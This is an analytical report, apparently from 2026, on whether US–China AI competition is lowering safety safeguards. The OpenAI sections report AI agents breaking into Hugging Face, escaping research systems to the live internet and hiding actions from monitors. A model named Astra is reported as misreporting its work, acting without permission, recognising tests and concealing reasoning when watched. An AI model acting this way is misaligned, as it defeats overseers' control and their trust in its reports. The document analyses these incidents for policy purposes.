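If safeguards weaken as the rivalry grows, the timing alone cannot prove that the rivalry is the cause. A new government may dislike regulation on principle, or a company may want to save money and cite China because the argument works well in Washington. It would help to know whether the company had asked for the same change before it had a serious Chinese competitor. If competition is responsible, safeguards should weaken most in products that face strong Chinese rivals, and companies should restore some of them when the pressure eases.

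Last, competition pushes safeguards all the way down only if no floor stops the decline. In Armstrong's model, the cuts end at a safety of 0.6 when enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, well above the minimum. Laws, lawsuits and customers can also set floors. If developers abandon their voluntary promises but keep doing everything that California requires, competition has lowered safeguards only as far as the law allows. Safeguards would fall to the level of the laxest competitor only if the floor were removed, for example if legislators repealed a safety law because a rival country had none.

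## Whether safeguards are in fact falling

American officials and developers loosened several safeguards in 2025 and early 2026, but since July 2026 the leading developers in both countries have mostly added restraints. When competition did push an American company to weaken its promises, the rival was usually another American company. In a real race to the bottom, safeguards would weaken in response to a rival's move, and no minimum standard would limit how far they fell.

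### China as a reason to deregulate

American politicians and companies often cite China when they ask for lighter rules. Trump and OpenAI did so in 2025 over copyrighted training data, and Representative Brett Guthrie apparently did in 2026 over a privacy bill that would override state laws. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump wrote that the United States was in a race with adversaries, presumably China above all, and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

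These statements show which arguments politicians expect to work, but politicians can cite China to justify what they already wanted. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, which ended the duty to report safety tests to the government. Domestic politics explains this decision at least as well as competition with China does. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform six months earlier, complaining that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, so R1 cannot have prompted it.

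The attempts to block state laws also have a domestic explanation, since companies dislike following many different sets of rules, whatever China does. But not every company wanted this. Amodei recalls publicly fighting the 2025 attempt in an essay that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

OpenAI, by contrast, has become more supportive of regulation. In March 2025 it complained that state laws burdened American developers more than Chinese ones. It now wants mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do, and has endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on AI-enabled biological threats. A large company may support rules because it can afford to comply with them and smaller competitors cannot. But Chinese models have come closer to the frontier since March 2025, so if fear of China determined OpenAI's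 view of regulation, it would probably want fewer rules by now.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for an adjustment: OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

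Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) summarizes it as saying that OpenAI might have to cut corners if someone else does, which leaves out the clause's conditions. Those conditions matter, but they would not stop a gradual decline, because a company that always stays slightly more careful than its most careless rival can still lower its safeguards every time that rival does.

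The clause applies equally to a release by DeepSeek or xAI. OpenAI is not known to have used it, and in August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI's testing practice in 2025 is stronger evidence of a decline. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats a *Financial Times* report that the company gave safety testers only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some OpenAI researchers also said that the company no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that automated tools had made testing faster. That could explain part of the change, but probably not all of it, since someone testing a current model called the new schedule reckless.

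City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was racing, but a Chinese company also had some influence. A week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases". This is the most direct link between a Chinese model and earlier American releases, although Altman did not say that OpenAI would test less.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

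Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. The old version required Anthropic to pause training or delay a release if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever other companies did. Firstpost reports that the company has removed that requirement. Anthropic told Business Insider that its reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

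In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and finished only after more powerful models had come out. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the stricter safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable government hackers, might be impossible for one company alone.

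Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the most careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely. So the company weakened its promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, which is one way a race to the bottom can start.

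An appendix sets out what Anthropic will still do, depending on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon match it | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
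| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the deepest cuts to safety. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. The second commitment treats the race as a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if the other side cooperates too.

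The rewrite kept the safeguards on models already in use. Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as its existing filters and access controls against biological and chemical weapons. It has also added regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. But it wrote the old promise mainly for models more dangerous than those it had at the time, and dropped it as such models came closer. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company think it broke its commitments.

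Anthropic's announcement does not mention China. In February 2026 every frontier model was American, so the companies most likely to overtake Anthropic during a pause were OpenAI and Google.

### Kimi K3 and the open releases

According to Forkast, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026, four days after the British and American testers reported that its safeguards did little against hacking. Moonshot is not known to have published its own tests of how criminals could misuse the model.

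This release was careless, but it is hard to call it a fall in safeguards, because Moonshot had no public safety framework to weaken and earlier Chinese open models had similar gaps. The danger had still grown, as Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for an earlier open-weight model. If safeguards stay equally weak while models get better at hacking, the public is less protected. Developers also cannot take back an open release when competition eases, and The Decoder quotes a warning that open models' hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

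Rivalry with American companies probably influenced Moonshot's decision to publish its weights. ChinaTalk explains that open weights have won Chinese companies trust, users and name recognition abroad while their models trail the frontier. But Chinese developers were already publishing weights in 2023, before any of the American cuts described here, and they also compete with one another for users. Moonshot was following an established business strategy, so its release is poor evidence that it lowered its standards in response to anyone.

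### Chinese developers remove hacking skills

By October, Moonshot had become more careful, and it removed dangerous material about cyberattacks from the data it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Colville, this cut the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal made the increase about a sixth smaller than it would otherwise have been.

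Moonshot concluded that general improvements in its programming data had also made the model better at hacking. Artificial Analysis rated it the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity and found that it refused none of the test questions on safety grounds. Moonshot argues that defenders also need such a model. Still, the company added a real safeguard and then publicly released a model that is much better at hacking than its last one.

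Other Chinese developers took similar steps. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson write that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. In August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. A DeepSeek researcher said at a conference in November that the company was exploring limits on some of its models' capabilities, Colville reports.

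Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship closed. This is the weakest evidence of new caution, because Alibaba had generally done the same with its earlier Qwen Max models, and closed weights also protect its prices.

These moves have several possible causes:

- **Fear of misuse.** CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that models would soon reach a level where they could do real harm.
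- **Pressure from the state.** On October 16 the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI that can attack critical infrastructure. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only a week later, so it must have cleaned the training data before the draft appeared. Officials may have warned companies privately, and the draft could have influenced Tencent's later release more directly.
- **Rivalry.** Charles Li of the security firm TeamT5 told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset to keep from other countries. On this view, the state wants to keep such models from foreigners but may still want them for itself.

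State pressure could also have encouraged faster releases. ChinaTalk points out that companies had a reason to publish large models before the draft became final, because models already public would be exempt from the license requirement. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, during the comment period, but there is no evidence that it published sooner because of the draft.

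Hacking is one of the areas where Chinese models trail American ones most. A company that put catching up above everything else would not give up 9.5 points on hacking, so Moonshot's decision to do so is evidence against premise 4, even though the model became more capable.

### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI raised its safeguards after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for hacking in the company's framework. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that new monitoring added about 20%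 to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

Anthropic did not follow with a similar pause, saying its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one. Axios noted that neither company was stopping development.

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. Two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors,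 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

Soon afterwards OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz judged that this left Anthropic clearly ahead with Claude Opus 5.5 and urged Anthropic to hold back its next top models in return. Anthropic released two new ones on November 9.

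OpenAI thus slowed down while a close American rival was ahead of it and only weeks after Kimi K3 had appeared, whereas in a race to the bottom it would be expected to speed up. It most likely slowed down because it feared another break-in, after having to inform more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It also had a commercial reason to do so, because customers do not want an agent that misreports its own work.

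The new caution has limits, though. Rodriguez reports that the original Astra recognized tests about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. Testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI has since said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training should have no live internet access and that each model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of use.

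### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Anthropic said it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by even six months (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

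The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as does all the work at its competitors. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the company needs to do more safety work each month to keep up.

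Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before it sold shares to the public, and it continued to release products on schedule. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic may therefore gain from looking careful, which would lower the financial cost of the delay. But a delay can improve security even if it is good for business.

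Competition with China does limit how cautious Anthropic is willing to be. Amodei rejects a complete stop to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Because of such competition, a company can strengthen its safeguards and still leave them weaker than it would otherwise choose.

### Which of the four signs are present

Safeguards have fallen in some places. The federal reporting duty is gone, Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do, and OpenAI probably tested less thoroughly in 2025 than in 2023. But OpenAI now contains and monitors its models more strictly than before the July break-in, and several Chinese developers have started to limit their models' hacking skills. It is doubtful that these additions have kept up with the danger, given how much better the models have become at hacking.

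There is little evidence that the cuts to safeguards followed cuts by a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote that a competitor might be careless, but neither cited a Chinese company that had lowered its safeguards. No Chinese developer is known to have dropped a safeguard because an American developer did.

Anthropic itself says that competition caused at least some of the weakening. In a July 2026 letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The evidence that rivalry with China in particular lowered safeguards is much weaker, and consists mainly of politicians' statements and Altman's promise of earlier releases.

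Laws and government action have limited the decline in safeguards. California's law is still in force, the Senate refused to block state laws, and the US government took Anthropic's models offline in June despite the rivalry with China. Chinese chatbots still need official clearance before launch. But these minimum protections are weak against catastrophic risks. California's law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because developers choose their own thresholds and Anthropic can meet the law's requirements through a separate document.

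## What policies people draw from the argument

Politicians, company heads and researchers have used the argument to support four policies: loosening American rules, widening the American lead before slowing down, restricting Chinese models, and agreeing with China on a common minimum. None of these policies depends on all four premises, so someone who rejects one premise may still have good reasons to support one of them.

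### Loosen the rules at home

The simplest conclusion is that the United States should regulate AI lightly to avoid losing to China. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that the country would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Trump said in Shenzhen in November that he would not allow strong regulation of AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But he also said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

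The case for repealing American safety rules depends on premise 3, that weaker guardrails make development faster. The gain in speed also has to be large compared with the American lead, or the United States risks little by keeping its rules. Premise 2, that Chinese developers face weaker guardrails, matters less than supporters of repeal suggest. If safety rules hold American companies back, repealing them would help those companies even if China's rules were stricter.

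But chips seem to matter far more than rules. Qian calls the supply of advanced chips and memory the binding constraint on Chinese developers, and no American safety law affects how many chips Huawei can make. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, said after the Shenzhen summit that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

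A supporter of lighter rules can reply that this large advantage in chips has produced a lead of only three to eight months, which one badly designed rule could erase. A licensing process that delayed every new model by six months would be a real handicap. But American developers face nothing like that. California's law does not make them wait for approval, and the federal order against Anthropic in June did not stop the company from training new models. The case for light regulation is therefore much stronger against rules Congress might pass than against existing ones.

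### Widen the lead, then slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up AI development and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

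His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic has committed to this step.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
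- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Competition from China limits how far the second step can go. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead and Chinese projects did not slow, the Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". To do so, he would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protect models better against theft and stop unauthorized distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

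The Trump administration has adopted some of the measures that widen the US lead, but not the slowdown. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies might rent them, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

Amodei's policy depends on premise 1 more than the other policies do, because the size of the lead determines the size of the slowdown. It also assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down too, and that letting them get ahead would be dangerous. It depends little on whether China's laws on ethics or data are weaker.

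Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, but the measured US lead is shorter than that. Even if American companies stopped all distillation of their models, their lead would be only about 13 months by the Institute for Progress's calculation. Democracies might be able to slow down for somewhat longer than their lead suggests, since Chinese developers who copy American models would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. Still, democracies acting alone could probably gain only part of the time Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from coordination with China, which he proposes only "to the extent this is possible".

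Qian objects that no lead may ever count as large enough. Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter chip controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but none had a specific size of lead in mind. Judging by their policies, they always want a larger one, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. One way to extend the lead is to let AI speed up its own development, which is what Amodei most wants to slow.

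Amodei's rule allows a slowdown of up to the length of today's lead, without requiring a larger lead first. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is well within that limit. Qian's objection is much stronger against officials who say they will regulate once the country is further ahead. They could answer it by committing in advance to a specific lead in months and a way of measuring it.

Others question whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei thinks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also count. Bauschard adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it. A defender of Amodei could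 point to hacking, where a model that finds flaws a few months before the other side can fix them might do serious damage. This danger is plausible but much narrower than military domination.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom but does not want the industry to police itself. Anthropic was then winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, so a general slowdown might have suited it. Amodei partly addresses this concern by asking governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company. But because laws take time, he also wants companies to start setting standards among themselves, which Karpf distrusts.

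### Test, restrict or replace Chinese models

The two House committees that investigated Chinese models in American companies made 12 recommendations in November 2026. They want the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them, according to Yeni Şafak. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek, and the committees want to extend that restriction to other Chinese developers. They also want the United States to build competitive open-weight models.

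Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, proposes a slower route. CAISI would test each important Chinese model and publish the results quickly. In early 2025, it tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of the model's release, but the results were not published for months. The former official estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

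NIST would then work with American developers on standards for any model, American or foreign, covering jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". NIST cannot make these standards binding, but federal contracts can require them, as they have with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information. Finally, the Commerce Department could use the test results to restrict particular developers or uses. It has taken similar steps before, prohibiting the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 and certain Chinese technology for internet-connected cars in 2025. The official opposes an immediate ban because nobody can recall weights already downloaded, and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

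Both proposals depend on a version of premise 2, that Chinese models themselves are less safe, but not on the United States being ahead or on weak guardrails making developers faster. They also treat Chinese origin as a large part of the problem, which is doubtful. In Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, Nvidia's American open-weight model did worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so hijacking standards applied regardless of origin would exclude some American models too. Political bias is more clearly tied to Chinese origin, because China's content rules require it.

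Restrictions would also be expensive for American users, since American models can cost far more than Chinese ones. MacCarthy says the search company Perplexity and the legal software company Harvey also use Chinese models, and doubts that other countries would join a boycott. Since the order against Anthropic in June, those countries have known that an American model can become unavailable overnight without explanation.

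Uren, writing for *Lawfare*, finds the House report "a bit handwavy" about security. The report warns that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but that is true of any AI system, and companies such as DoorDash already take precautions. Uren thinks the bigger risk is that cheap Chinese models are good enough to outcompete American ones, and that the best recommendation is to support an American open-weight alternative.

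The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee do have some concrete evidence. They describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. They also report that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. But these examples support a different policy, because a ban on Chinese models in American agencies would not stop a criminal from downloading one, and an American open-weight model would give the criminal another choice.

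Restricting use makes more sense as protection against hidden flaws and dependence on a foreign supplier. For example, Kimi K3's license requires companies that sell access to AI models and earn more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Just Security. Those risks may justify a ban for a power grid or a defense contractor even if the evidence is incomplete, but probably not for a company that uses a Chinese model to answer customers' questions about refunds.

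### Agree on a common minimum

The two governments could also agree on minimum safeguards. They took their first important step in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024)). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)).

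In September 2026, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept chip controls out of the talks. China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese announcement still called it AI, as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

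Neither government said what counts as an incident or which agencies would run the channel. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, Trump said they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" means, BigGo Finance reports.

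Bessent also said that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. This goes further than the 2024 statement, but China has not confirmed it in the same words. Its account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but does not mention any limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at a summit in Miami in mid-December.

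MacCarthy makes the fullest case for going further. He argues that each country fears the other's models could help attack its networks. Without some assurance of safety, both will ban foreign models, and their own companies and researchers will lose useful tools. He proposes that a neutral technical body set safety standards covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorized auditors would test every model against these standards before release. The United States could enforce them on Chinese open-weight models by requiring sites such as Hugging Face to host only certified models. China already reviews chatbots before release and could add these tests to that review.

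Mutual restraint of this kind requires each side to hold back if the other does, as in a stag hunt, and to be able to tell whether the other has. It does not depend on who leads or whose rules are weaker.

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) warns that China uses talk of global governance to spread standards that suit it. China proposed international AI initiatives in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and its rules treat safety primarily as regime security. For example, one safety benchmark from a government think tank tests models' answers about territorial sovereignty and national policies. If other countries adopted such standards, Chinese companies could export to them more easily, while American companies would face higher costs and political dilemmas.

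The warning is a good reason to keep political content out of any agreement, and MacCarthy's three dangers include none. But it does not justify staying out of negotiations. Wong and Fedasiuk themselves want the United States to take part, because China would otherwise write more of the rules.

### What each side could check

Released open-weight models are the easiest to test. CAISI can download a Chinese model and test it without anyone's permission, and a Chinese institute can do the same with an American one. These tests reveal nothing about models that a company keeps internal, where dangers such as loss of control may appear first.

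Evaluators would have to work inside the companies to check those models, as Amodei proposes for democratic countries. It is hard to imagine Anthropic admitting evaluators chosen by Beijing, or DeepSeek admitting evaluators chosen by Washington, since either group could learn how to copy the models. Auditors from a third country might be more acceptable, but they would still see valuable secrets.

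A limit on training would be harder to check. Inspectors could look for large data centers and count the chips, but outside estimates of China's computing power are so uncertain that much of it could go unnoticed. Promises about military decisions are harder still to check, because a weapon looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved its target. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the Shenzhen understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

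The incident channel needs much less verification. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, a quick warning could help convince Beijing that it was not under attack. Beijing might not believe the warning, but it would have more information than it would without one. The channel is therefore a sensible place to start, though it does not limit what either country builds.

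### How China sees American policy

Xi said at the White House in September that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded to American calls for a slowdown by condemning fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and calling for open and inclusive development. The World Internet Conference report, by a mostly Chinese group of researchers, asked for tests before deployment, as MacCarthy does. In April, two Chinese experts who work on their government's AI diplomacy also argued for cooperation at a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in Washington. Wong and Fedasiuk treat their appearance as part of China's diplomatic campaign, which it may have been, but the experts' proposals could still be sincere and right.

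Some Chinese commentators think that Americans who want to slow AI development and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. In an article from the state-run *Global Times* that Sputnik republished, the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua said that American officials want to preserve their country's dominance and that companies call for a slowdown so that competitors can't catch up. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the Commerce Ministry, said that Americans assume other countries would treat them the way they would treat other countries.

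State media presumably chose these experts for their views. The experts are wrong that no company will slow down, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training, though only briefly. But they describe part of Amodei's plan accurately. He openly wants to keep China as far behind as possible.

That aim makes the last step of his plan harder. A joint limit on training would preserve the American lead, so China has little reason to accept one unless it gets something in return, such as chips or research. Trump has offered little so far. HeadTopics reports that he has suggested Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that in September he said the United States would not share its AI advances with China because the United States was so far ahead.
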